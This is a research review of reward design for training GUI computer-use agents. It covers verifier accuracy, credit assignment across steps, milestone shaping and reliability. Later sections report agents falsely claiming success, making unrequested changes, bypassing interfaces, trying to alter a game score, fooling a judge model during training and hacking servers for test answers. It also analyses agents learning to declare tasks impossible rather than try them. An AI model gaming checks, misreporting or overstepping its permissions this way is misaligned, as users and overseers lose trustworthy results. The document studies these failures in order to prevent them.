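It is harder to explain why the correction should help, because the formula only shifts and scales the rewards and doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. It would have no effect under GRPO, which would cancel the change by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference on average to policy-gradient methods, though it can affect training stability. The gains may therefore come from larger rewards, which act like a higher learning rate, or from chance. The results table doesn't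 report the spread over repeated runs.

### Does precision matter more than recall?

Several teams think false positives do more harm than false negatives. Sumyk and Kosovan argue that a false positive reinforces wrong behaviour, while a false negative mainly slows learning. Bai and colleagues accept their rubric's lower recall for a similar reason.

The argument suits WebGym, which trains the agent to imitate accepted rollouts and ignores rejected ones. A false negative there loses one good rollout, but a false positive trains the agent to copy a failure. The argument fits GRPO less well, because a success that is wrongly rejected gets a negative advantage, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

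Under GRPO, reducing false positives helps more early in training or on hard tasks, when the agent rarely succeeds, and reducing false negatives helps more once it usually succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, reducing the share of failures that are accepted from 10% to 5% raises the strength of the signal from 0.59 to 0.71. Increasing the share of successes that are accepted from 85% to 90% raises it only to 0.62. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the first change raises the signal from 0.54 to 0.57, and the second raises it to 0.62.

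The calculation assumes that mistakes are random within each group. If a judge always accepts one kind of failure, a policy can learn to produce that failure, and collecting more rollouts won't help. This is the best argument for putting precision first. But consistent false negatives also do lasting harm, because they teach the agent to avoid a method that works.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, StepCritic rejected few successes but accepted many failures, and agents trained with it were weaker than those trained with GSAR. StepCritic was also much less accurate than GSAR overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

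In Wan and colleagues' experiments, however, SeekJudge trained better agents than CUAJudge and OS-Themis despite its lower precision. On a set of rollouts labelled by programs, SeekJudge had a precision of 85.3% and a recall of 85.0%, compared with 90.5% and 78.0% for CUAJudge and 88.4% and 63.1% for OS-Themis. Part of SeekJudge's advantage may come from its graded reward. When the reward was only a yes or no, its lead over CUAJudge on the Impress tasks with UI-TARS was 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance.

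## How is the reward for a whole task shared among its steps?

A verifier gives one number for a whole rollout, but training changes the probability of each action separately. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for how much of that number each action gets. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose an agent tries twice to add Ana Ruiz to the contacts (leaving out the last action, which declares the task done):

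- In rollout A, it opens Contacts, taps the plus button, taps an empty part of the form, enters the name, enters the number and taps Save. It succeeds in six steps, one of them wasted.
- In rollout B, it opens Contacts, taps the plus button, enters the name, enters the number and presses Back, which discards the contact.

Basic GRPO gives every step of A an advantage of +1, including the wasted tap, and every step of B an advantage of −1, including entering the right name.

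Some of these errors cancel out. Opening Contacts gets +1 from A and −1 from B. Over many rollouts, an action that makes no difference to success has an average advantage of about zero, and an action that helps has a positive one. Uniform credit is therefore right on average but noisy, and rollouts on a running device are too slow to average away much noise. More rollouts wouldn't remove the wasted tap either. As long as it never costs the agent the task, nothing discourages it. (WebGym's training handles one kind of waste separately, by filtering out repeated actions.)

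### Comparing like with like

One remedy is to score every step and compare each step with the same-numbered step in other rollouts. *Back to the Definition* (2026) explains that the first steps are comparable because all rollouts start from the same situation, but later steps may not be because the situations can differ. The fourth step is entering the name in rollout A and entering the number in rollout B, so comparing their scores shows little about how good either step was.

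GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, instead compares actions taken on the same screen. It scores each action by the final reward, discounted by how many steps later the reward arrives. Suppose the discount is 0.95 per step and a third rollout, C, succeeds without the wasted tap. On the empty form, the wasted tap in A scores 0.857, while entering the name scores 0.903 in both A and C. Among these three actions, the wasted tap has an advantage of −1.41 and the other two have +0.71. But B also reached the empty form and scores 0 there, and including it raises the wasted tap's advantage to +0.50. A later mistake in one rollout can therefore hide the difference between a wasted action and a useful one in another.

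In *ClawGUI* (2026), replacing GRPO with GiGPO raised success from 14.5% to 17.1% on the GUI-only tasks in the phone test MobileWorld. *AgentOPSD* (2026) instead uses the gap between a teacher model and the agent to update an estimate of success after each turn. It then adjusts the turn's advantage based on how much the estimate changed.

### MobileRL: choosing and weighting rollouts

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, keep a single advantage per rollout but change which rollouts the agent learns from and how much each success is worth. Their shortest-path adjustment pays less for longer successes:

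$$R_i = r_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{T_i - T_{\min}}{T_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $T_i$ is the number of steps, $T_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest success on that task, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A failed attempt gets zero reward even if it is short.

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and a five-step success in the group, A's reward is 0.92. If the other six of the eight attempts fail, the five-step success has an advantage of +1.83 and A has +1.63. The wasted tap is still strongly reinforced because the penalty applies to the whole rollout. If all eight attempts succeed, seven in five steps and A in six, A's advantage is −2.65 whatever the value of $\alpha$, the same as if A had been the only failure. The update then discourages every action in A, including the tap on Save.

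Xu and colleagues argue that equal rewards favour long rollouts, because these contribute more terms to the update. But the loss function in their paper divides each rollout's terms by its number of steps, which should cancel this effect.

The adjustment can also favour a risky shortcut. Suppose one route always works in ten steps and another takes five steps but works only 60% of the time. With $\alpha$ = 1, the safe route gets an average reward of 0.5 and the shortcut gets 0.6. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the safe route gets 0.75, which is more than the shortcut gets.

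MobileRL also stores the rollouts with the highest advantages and mixes a limited share of them into later updates. This favours hard tasks, because rare successes have the highest advantages. (ARPO, another method for GUI agents, also replays past experience.)

The remaining part of the method, failure filtering, saves computing time. If every attempt at a task fails for two epochs in a row, the task enters a three-epoch cooldown. Its sampling weight becomes $e^{-f}$, where $f$ is the number of consecutive failed epochs, so two failed epochs reduce the weight to 0.14. After the cooldown, the task is permanently removed, even though the agent might have learned it later. With eight attempts per epoch, an agent that succeeds at a task one time in twenty has a 44% chance of failing all sixteen attempts in two consecutive epochs.

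Xu and colleagues removed the parts in turn, using a 7B model and averaging AndroidWorld results over three runs:

| Version | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.1% |
| Without the shortest-path adjustment | 69.1% |
| Without failure filtering | 64.8% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without replay or the shortest-path adjustment | 58.5% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.8% |

Replay and filtering matter most. The shortest-path adjustment adds only about two tasks, though it also makes the agent finish in fewer steps. With neither replay nor the adjustment, training collapsed after about 30 steps. The agent without filtering was still improving when its 100 training steps ran out, so part of the benefit of filtering is speed. The paper labels the last row as the version without its algorithm, but its score matches that of the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the table doesn't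 show how much the full method improves on plain GRPO.

### ADMIRE: rewards for milestones

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADMIRE, a method that gives different rewards to different steps. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reads the successful rollout and writes a short list of essential steps, with placeholders for details such as names. For the contact task, the list might be to open Contacts, tap the plus button, enter the name, enter the number and save. If the agent later finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

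In later rollouts, a small language model measures how closely the description of each action resembles the next milestone on the list. If the similarity $s_t$ exceeds 0.75, the step counts as a hit and the list moves on to the next milestone. The milestone reward depends on how the rollout ended:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} s_t\,h_t & \text{if the rollout succeeded} \\[1ex] \dfrac{k}{K} + 0.5\,s_t\,h_t & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

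Here, $h_t$ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, $k$ is the number of milestones reached, and $K$ is the number on the list. The step's total reward is the outcome (1 or 0) plus 0.3$M_t$, with a penalty for invalid actions. The weight of 0.3 shrinks by 1% per epoch. GRPO then compares all the steps in the group with one another.

With a similarity of 0.9 for every hit, A and B have these advantages:

| Step | Plain GRPO | ADMIRE |
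|---|---|---|
| Useful steps in A | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Wasted tap in A | +1.00 | +0.39 |
| Correct steps in B | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| Back in B | −1.00 | −1.32 |

ADMIRE ranks the steps sensibly within each rollout, but it still reinforces the wasted tap and discourages the correct steps in B. This calculation follows the paper's text, where $k$ is the total for the rollout. In the pseudocode, $k$ is a running count, so pressing Back in B would get a higher reward (0.24) than opening Contacts (0.195).

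The larger benefit is in groups where every attempt fails. Plain GRPO learns nothing from these groups, while ADMIRE can favour the attempts that reached more milestones. But ADMIRE needs at least one earlier success on a task to write its list of milestones. By epoch 100, 83.8% of the training tasks had a list, and by the end 92.7% did.

Zheng and colleagues compared three rewards on AndroidWorld. The process reward adds a verdict from GPT-4o on whether each step was helpful:

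| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

Each model completed five more tasks with ADMIRE than with the outcome reward. The paper emphasises ADMIRE's advantage on hard tasks, where the 7B model completed four of 21 tasks (19.0%) with ADMIRE, two (9.5%) with the outcome reward and three (14.3%) before training. The outcome-trained model's scores by difficulty imply that it completed 42 tasks, but its overall score implies 46.

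In the ablations, performance fell most when failed rollouts no longer received the $k/K$ term. Adding this term to successful rollouts also lowered performance. The 7B model reached 41.4% with fixed lists written by people, so most of the gain doesn't depend on updating the lists.

The matching was correct on 81.3% of 500 labelled pairs of milestones and actions, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o, but it took 11 seconds instead of 780. It compares only text and doesn't check the screen, so it could count an action described as "tap Save" as a hit even if the tap missed the button.

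### LACL-GUI: comparing rollouts by length

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, replace GRPO's advantage with a loss that treats success and failure as two classes. Their method, LACL-GUI, builds on an earlier one called REAL. Each rollout $j$ has a score $s_j$, the average change in the log-probability of its actions since the agent produced it. The loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{successes}} e^{-\tilde{s}_j/\lambda}\Big) + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{failures}} e^{\hat{s}_j/\lambda}\Big)$$

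It falls as successful rollouts become more likely and failed ones less likely. REAL uses the plain scores, while LACL-GUI adjusts them:

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j + \epsilon\,(T_j - \bar{T}), \qquad \hat{s}_j = s_j + \epsilon\,(E_j - \bar{E})$$

$T_j$ is the length of a successful attempt, and $E_j$ is roughly the number of steps a failed attempt continues after its screenshots stop resembling those of the shortest known success. The bars mark weighted averages over the group, $\epsilon$ is 0.03, and $\lambda$ is 1.

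Shorter successful attempts get more weight, but longer ones are still reinforced. Gu and colleagues describe two successful attempts to switch the image editor GIMP to its light theme. One took 6 steps, and the other took 27, with many repeated clicks on the same menu item. If their scores are equal, the longer attempt gets 53% of the shorter one's weight. In the contact task, one wasted tap reduces A's weight by only 3%.

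The method penalizes failures less when they went wrong late. B matches the successful route until its final action, so $E$ is 1. A five-step failure that opens the wrong app at the start has an $E$ of 5 and gets 13% more weight. One weakness of this rule is that it treats a failed attempt along a different but valid route as if it went wrong early. Another is that it penalizes an attempt that gives up right after a mistake less than one that makes the same mistake and tries to recover.

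On OSWorld, an 8B model scored 50.0% with LACL-GUI, 47.3% with REAL and 47.2% with GRPO, up from 42.7% before training. A 4B model scored 44.5%, 43.0% and 42.2%, respectively. Gu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 222 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, leaving out the Chrome and multi-app tasks, and reported the checkpoint with the best test score. LACL-GUI's 2.8-point lead over GRPO with the 8B model is about six tasks, and the results table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs.

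On the 70 tasks that all three 8B versions completed, the untrained model took an average of 19.8 steps, REAL 9.1 and LACL-GUI 8.2. Training on outcomes alone removed most of the extra steps, even though nothing in REAL favors short rollouts.

### When is an intermediate reward safe?

An extra reward can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose an agent earns 1 for saving the contact and a bonus of 0.3 whenever it opens the contact form. Saving the contact takes five steps and earns 1.3. But the agent can also open the form with the plus button, press Back, and repeat. If it has 20 steps and uses the first to open Contacts, it can open the form ten times and earn 3.0 without saving the contact.

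Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the share of the task already done. On moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra

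$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and vice versa.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the rollout ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. If the form in the loop has a potential of 0.3 and the contact list has a potential of 0, then with $\gamma$ = 1, opening the form adds 0.3 and leaving it subtracts 0.3, so going round the loop adds nothing.

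*Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds that this form is also necessary because, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward. A good potential therefore speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

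Milestones can take this form. Let $\Phi$ be the share of the five contact milestones reached so far, and 0 once the attempt ends. With $\gamma$ = 1, the rewards are:

| Rollout | Contacts | Plus | Wasted tap | Name | Number | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ends with Save | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |
| B, ends with Back | +0.2 | +0.2 | | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

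The credit is now assigned correctly, since the wasted tap earns nothing and the whole penalty in B falls on pressing Back. An algorithm that estimates a separate advantage for each step can use this, but basic GRPO uses only the totals, which are still 1 and 0. If every rollout in a group fails, every total is still zero and the agent learns nothing. Milestones help GRPO with hard tasks by giving some failed rollouts higher totals than others, which necessarily breaks the theorem's condition.

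### Do milestone rewards for GUI agents qualify?

ADMIRE's reward doesn't. A failed rollout keeps its milestone credit, and no step loses credit for undoing progress. However, ADMIRE has other protections. The agent must reach the milestones in order, so it can't collect the same one repeatedly by opening and closing the form. (The pseudocode leaves a gap here, because the last milestone on the list can match again.)

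With the milestone reward weighted at 0.3, a step in a failed rollout earns at most 0.45 if each milestone counts once, while a valid step in a successful rollout earns at least 1. Above a weight of 0.67, some steps in failed rollouts could earn more than some in successful ones. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, performance remained good at weights between 0.3 and 0.75 but was lower at 0.9.

MobileRL's length adjustment doesn't qualify either, but the change is partly intended, since users prefer an agent that finishes sooner. LACL-GUI proves a different theorem, that its adjustments barely change the value of the loss when $\epsilon$ is small. But the method works by changing the gradients, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

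MiRA, a method for web agents from Google DeepMind, is the closest to the safe form. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) use Gemini 2.5 Pro to write subgoals for each task, then train a second model to predict progress $P$ from 0 to 1. Each step earns an extra $\alpha[P(s') - P(s)]$. They state that the theorem doesn't cover their method, because the formula omits $\gamma$ and they train the model that predicts final success separately, on outcomes alone.

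The missing $\gamma$ does little harm by itself. It is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of $\alpha(1-\gamma)P(s')$ per step for staying in a state with high progress, which is less than 0.003 when $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\alpha$ = 0.3 and progress is 0.9. The credit left over at the end of a failed rollout matters more, and it grows with $\alpha$. An earlier version of the paper, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), reports success rates on validation tasks of 30.9% to 32.1% for weights from 0 to 0.1, and a peak of 36.4% at a weight of 0.3. With large weights, the agent pursued subgoals at the expense of the task.

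### Outcome reward or dense reward?

The main argument for rewarding only the outcome is that intermediate signals may not match what the task needs. In a check of MiRA's subgoals, about 21% of the rollouts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40% of the successful rollouts missed at least one subgoal. An outcome reward accepts any route that completes the task. MobileRL's training, which relies mainly on outcomes, raised its 9B model's success rate on AndroidWorld from 66.2% to 80.2%, while the model's match with recorded high-level steps in AndroidControl fell from 77.5% to 73.9%.

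The argument for dense rewards is strongest when the agent often gets partway and then stalls. Wang and colleagues found that 42% to 49% of failures on WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, were of this kind. MiRA raised a 12B model's success rate on the 165-task version, WebArena-Lite, to 43.0%, compared with a plateau of about 35% without the progress model. But rewarding every step doesn't always help. In ADMIRE's comparison, GPT-4o's verdicts on single steps gave the 7B model a lower score than the outcome reward alone.

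Dense rewards usually need extra computing, which makes it harder to compare them fairly:

| Comparison | Test | Scores | Is training compute equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACL-GUI and GRPO, 8B | 222 OSWorld tasks | 50.0% and 47.2% | Nearly: same training system and limit of 50 iterations |
| MobileRL with and without the length adjustment, 7B | AndroidWorld | 71.1% and 69.1% | Nearly: same budget of 100 training steps |
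| MiRA and WebRL, 12B | WebArena-Lite | 43.0% and 35.1% | Partly: the paper calls the budgets matched, but MiRA also pre-trains a progress model and uses Gemini to check subgoals |
| ADMIRE and outcome reward, 7B | AndroidWorld | 44.0% and 39.7% | No: ADMIRE takes 12.7% more time per epoch |
| Process and outcome reward, 7B | AndroidWorld | 36.2% and 39.7% | No: process reward takes 132.8% more time per epoch |

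MiRA's largest gain was over WebRL, an earlier method for web agents that relies on outcome rewards. The gap was similar on the full WebArena, where MiRA scored 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. With an 8B model, however, MiRA scored 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%, with standard errors of just over one percentage point each.

The two comparisons closest to equal compute show gains of only two to three points, and both test a preference for shorter rollouts instead of milestones. ADMIRE's 12.7% overhead is small enough that more outcome-reward training probably wouldn't close the gap, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. The same argument doesn't apply to process reward, because the outcome reward could have trained for 2.3 epochs in the time process reward took for one.

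## Which rewards make an agent reliable, and which invite shortcuts?

An agent can complete most of its tasks and still be too unreliable to leave alone with somebody's contacts or invoices. Researchers can measure reliability in four ways:

- how often the agent completes the same task on every one of several attempts
- how often it stops when the task is done, and only then
- how often it reports that an impossible task is impossible, without giving up on tasks it could complete
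- how often it leaves everything else on the device as it was

An outcome reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise directly encourages only the first of these, and does so weakly near the end.

### Succeeding every time

Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Their average reward is the same. But if they attempt every task five times, the first agent completes 80 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 33, because $0.8^5$ is about 0.33.

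Average reward also rises by the same amount whether the success rate on a task goes from 40% to 50% or from 90% to 100%. But the chance of five successes in a row rises from 1% to 3% in the first case and from 59% to 100% in the second.

GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, that multiplies the update by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on the task. This multiplier is 1.7 times as large at 90% success as at 50%. In practice, though, groups are small. With eight attempts per group, an agent that fails 1% of the time succeeds on every attempt in 92% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. The last few failures are therefore slow to remove.

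### Stopping when the task is done

GUI agents often report success when they have failed. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested ParaGUI, a system in which a planner divides a task among several GUI agents, and traced the causes of its 125 failures by hand. ParaGUI reported success in 111 of them. In the other 14, it reported failure or exhausted its budget.

A bare outcome reward does nothing to discourage false claims. If there is a 30% chance that the phone saved Ana Ruiz's contact, declaring success has an expected reward of 0.3, while admitting failure earns 0. Claiming success is never the worse choice. A designer could change this by subtracting a penalty $c$ for each false claim. Declaring success then pays only if

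$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the task is complete. With $c$ = 1, the agent should claim success only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $c$ = 4, more than 80%. The penalty needs no new verifier, because the existing one already decides whether the task is complete.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, three admit failure and three falsely claim success. Under GRPO, the advantages are:

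| How the attempt ended | Bare outcome reward | Penalty of 1 for a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| Admitted failure | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| False claim | −0.58 | −1.12 |

On hard tasks, the penalty could teach the agent to admit failure without trying. If no attempt in the group succeeds, every admission of failure gets a positive advantage, including one from an agent that gave up on the first screen.

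It would be better for the agent to open the saved contact and check it. The bare reward gives the agent some reason to do this, since it may be able to correct any mistake it finds. But *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes GUI agents that went through a plausible series of menus and dialogs, then declared success without checking that the file existed. XLANG Lab and its collaborators report that agents on OSWorld 2.0 used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

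Some teams add checks to the software around the model instead of changing its reward. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) adds a planner that looks for unfinished parts of the task before the agent stops. With this planner and modules for breaking out of loops and searching for help, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.5% on OSWorld, but false completion was still the most common failure. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) removed three such checks from its agent, and the score fell two points. The drop is not evidence that the checks helped, since neither of the lost tasks failed because a check was missing, and one had also failed in an earlier run with the checks in place.

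Agents can also stop too late. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop applications for blind users. Of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task, 410 (19.1%) involved stopping too early, carrying on to no effect or repeating an action. In one of them, the agent created a new Excel sheet as asked, but then kept adding sheets instead of declaring the task done. An outcome reward discourages this only if the verifier checks for extra sheets.

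### Admitting that a task is impossible

If every training task is possible, declaring a task impossible always earns zero, so the agent learns not to do it. The obvious remedy is to include impossible tasks and reward the agent for identifying them. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the requested feature. The agent passes these tasks by declaring them impossible. *WindowsWorld* (2026) has a similar scoring rule.

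This creates a shortcut for weak agents. Suppose 8% of the training tasks are impossible and the agent can't tell which. Calling every task impossible earns an average reward of 0.08. Trying every task earns 0.92$s$, where $s$ is the agent's success rate on the possible ones. If that rate is below 8.7%, giving up earns more reward than trying. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the threshold is 25%. A designer therefore needs to watch for false refusals, or add impossible tasks only when the agent is already fairly capable.

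*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on single screenshots. Models rewrote ordinary instructions to contain a conflict, so that the only correct response was to stop, and people checked the results. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as asking the agent to press Delete to save a file, while others contradict the screen, such as asking for the red button when every button is blue.

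Of the ten models Huang and colleagues tested, AgentCPM-GUI was the best at ordinary instructions and the worst at conflicting ones. They tried two remedies. The first is a prompt to check whether the instruction makes sense. The second, ConflictGuard, uses the same prompt and also adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations when these resemble the ones that conflicting instructions produce. The vector makes the agent more likely to stop.

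| Model | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory | Contradicted by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 with the prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with the prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

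GPT-5 improved by more than 45 points from a prompt alone, so it could already recognise many of the conflicts but didn't act on them. The prompt did little for some specialised agents, such as UI-Venus-1.5-8B, which stopped on no more than 4% of either kind of conflict. The test is strict about what counts as correct, since a sensible assistant might respond to "press Delete to save" by saving the file or asking a question. Neither remedy involves a reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could teach the same behaviour.

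A reward for recognising impossible tasks also needs a verifier that can recognise them. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label agents' work on 305 desktop tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals. People marked the current subgoal as infeasible 15.3% of the time. The strongest judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, did so only 5.1% of the time. More reasoning made the model less likely to mark a subgoal as infeasible, since the rate was 9.7% with reasoning turned off. Infeasibility is one of SeekJudge's seven measures, and Wan and colleagues instruct the judge not to treat the agent's mistakes as evidence that the goal is impossible.

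An agent can also wrongly declare a feasible task impossible. *Towards Hyper Agents* tested an ablated version of its agent on 50 OSWorld tasks, 14 of them impossible. The agent identified all 14 and completed 33 of the other 36. In one of its three failures, it found that neither of two photo programs was present and declared the task impossible, although earlier runs had completed it.

### Leaving everything else alone

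Suppose the phone has two contacts called Ana and the user asks the agent to text Ana that dinner is at eight. If the agent picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of earning the reward. If it texts both, it passes every time under a check like AndroidWorld's, which only tests whether the right message was sent. An outcome reward alone then trains the agent to text both contacts, including the wrong one.

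*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes across 11 leading models and 2,211 runs. They occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, so filtering for success lowered the rate only slightly. These agents used tools instead of a graphical interface, and the benchmark contains deliberate traps, so the figures don't estimate how often such changes occur in everyday use.

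Side effects were much rarer in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026). Its validators check only for the requested result, so the researchers separately audited the requests in more than 5,800 runs and found few writes that the task hadn't called for. They expect more side effects on harder tasks, since each task they tested ran in one session on one platform.

The simplest check is to compare the device's state before and after the attempt. For the contact task, the program would allow one new row in the contacts database and fail the attempt if anything else had changed. This is harder on a real computer, because logs, caches and timestamps change all the time and someone has to list the harmless changes. The comparison also misses effects outside the device, such as an order at an online shop.

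*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) checks the actions themselves. The agent operates apps on a simulated phone through tools instead of the screen. It can read as much as it likes, but the actions that change something must match a minimal reference list, with none missing or extra, in any order that respects their dependencies. On 450 labelled runs, this verifier had a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%, compared with 53% and 83% for a model that judged the whole run at once.

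A check this strict can reject reasonable attempts. An attempt fails if the agent sends a message through a different app from the one used in the reference. It can also fail if the agent adds a calendar event at the wrong time and then corrects it. The check works best when the instruction leaves little choice about what to change.

A judge model can score looser tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a separate pass over the rollout to check for side effects, because no rubric can list every possible mistake. An unrequested item in a shopping cart almost always makes the rollout fail on outcome, but it lowers the separate process score only in proportion to its seriousness. Having both scores is useful for training because the agent can still get credit for finding the right product.

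Hu and colleagues argue more generally that agents should be rewarded for "intent satisfaction under constraints" rather than task completion. For the text to Ana, the intent is that she gets the message, and the constraint is that it isn't sent to anyone else.

### Is it a fault to bypass the interface?

If a reward checks only the end state, an agent on a desktop can often earn it without using the graphical interface. In its review of OSWorld, written after July 2025, Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In a further 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. In one task, the agent has to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which it can do with a few lines of Python. OSWorld doesn't penalise this, and agents with code tools score considerably higher on its leaderboard than those restricted to the screen. Epoch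 AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet libraries when it had no code tool.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that bypassing the interface is a fault. It describes OSWorld 2.0 runs in which models booked a hotel suite and bought a train ticket by sending requests directly to the website's server, and another in which a model tried to change a game's recorded score instead of playing. It argues that models do this because they are bad at clicking, that some software can be used only through its interface, and that bypassing an interface can have unexpected effects. Steelman Labs is developing an agent that works through the screen, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

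*Terminal Agents Suffice* takes the other side, at least for business software. If the user wants a correct record in a database, the clicks have no value of their own, and a script may be faster. But its audit shows why the method can matter. On 12 tasks in the business platform ServiceNow, the agent with tools most often made its changes by creating a script that could run arbitrary code on the server. Few administrators would want to approve that method, even if the record was correct.

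A better test of a shortcut is whether the user would accept the result after seeing how the agent got it. A script that fills in a spreadsheet passes, but a false game score fails because the score was only meant to be evidence of playing. The objection to scripts is stronger in training, because an agent that earns its reward through them gets less practice operating the interface, which it needs for old bank software. A developer who wants the agent to learn that skill can remove the terminal from the training environment.

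Other loopholes come from what a check leaves out. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the way, a driving route also earns credit. The developers use adversarial tests and inspect agents' rollouts to find such gaps, and they also look for correct answers that the check would reject. Epoch AI found a similar gap in the original OSWorld. In a task that asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet at 260%, any lower zoom passes, even 10%.

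### What the final state hides

OSWorld-Pro scores the whole rollout. Its tasks average 9.2 subgoals, each depending on earlier ones, and a judge model decides which steps advance or complete them. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of the tasks. The older Opus 4.8 did slightly better, at 77.7%. Wang and colleagues compare Opus 5's result with 83.4% on OSWorld, but OSWorld-Pro's tasks are new and harder, averaging 3.45 applications each instead of 1.34, so the gap doesn't measure how much end-state scoring misses.

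In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. An end-state check would have given that run full marks. Models differ in how long they pursue an impossible subgoal. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8, and the open model MiniMax M3 spent 80.7.

Subgoals also show how much of a failed task an agent completed. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 74.8% of tasks, about as many as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. If failed tasks have as many feasible subgoals on average as completed ones, GPT-5.6-Sol left about 27% of the subgoals in its failed tasks undone, and Opus 5 left about 59%.

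The headline scores depend heavily on the judge, which agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal. At 9.2 subgoals per task, it would get every subgoal right on only 57% of tasks if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figure should be higher, but a lead of one or two points still means little. Wang and colleagues suggest using subgoals as a training reward in future work. Such a reward would need to prevent agents from collecting intermediate bonuses without finishing the task.

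### When training finds the verifier's weakness

All these gaps matter more in training than in testing, because the policy gets thousands of chances to find them and the algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward. Froger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on Gaia2's search tasks, where only the final answer counts. Instead of answering, the agent learned to send messages that contained no meaningful information but that the judge model wrongly accepted. The messages became more elaborate as training went on. The exploit stopped after the researchers added a second check, which assessed the style of the message regardless of the task.

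The verifier's 99% precision wouldn't have predicted this, because it was measured on runs by existing models, and a policy in training produces outputs that those models never would. Stronger agents can also take more extreme shortcuts during tests. Wang and colleagues cite a security incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked outside servers to obtain a test's answers.

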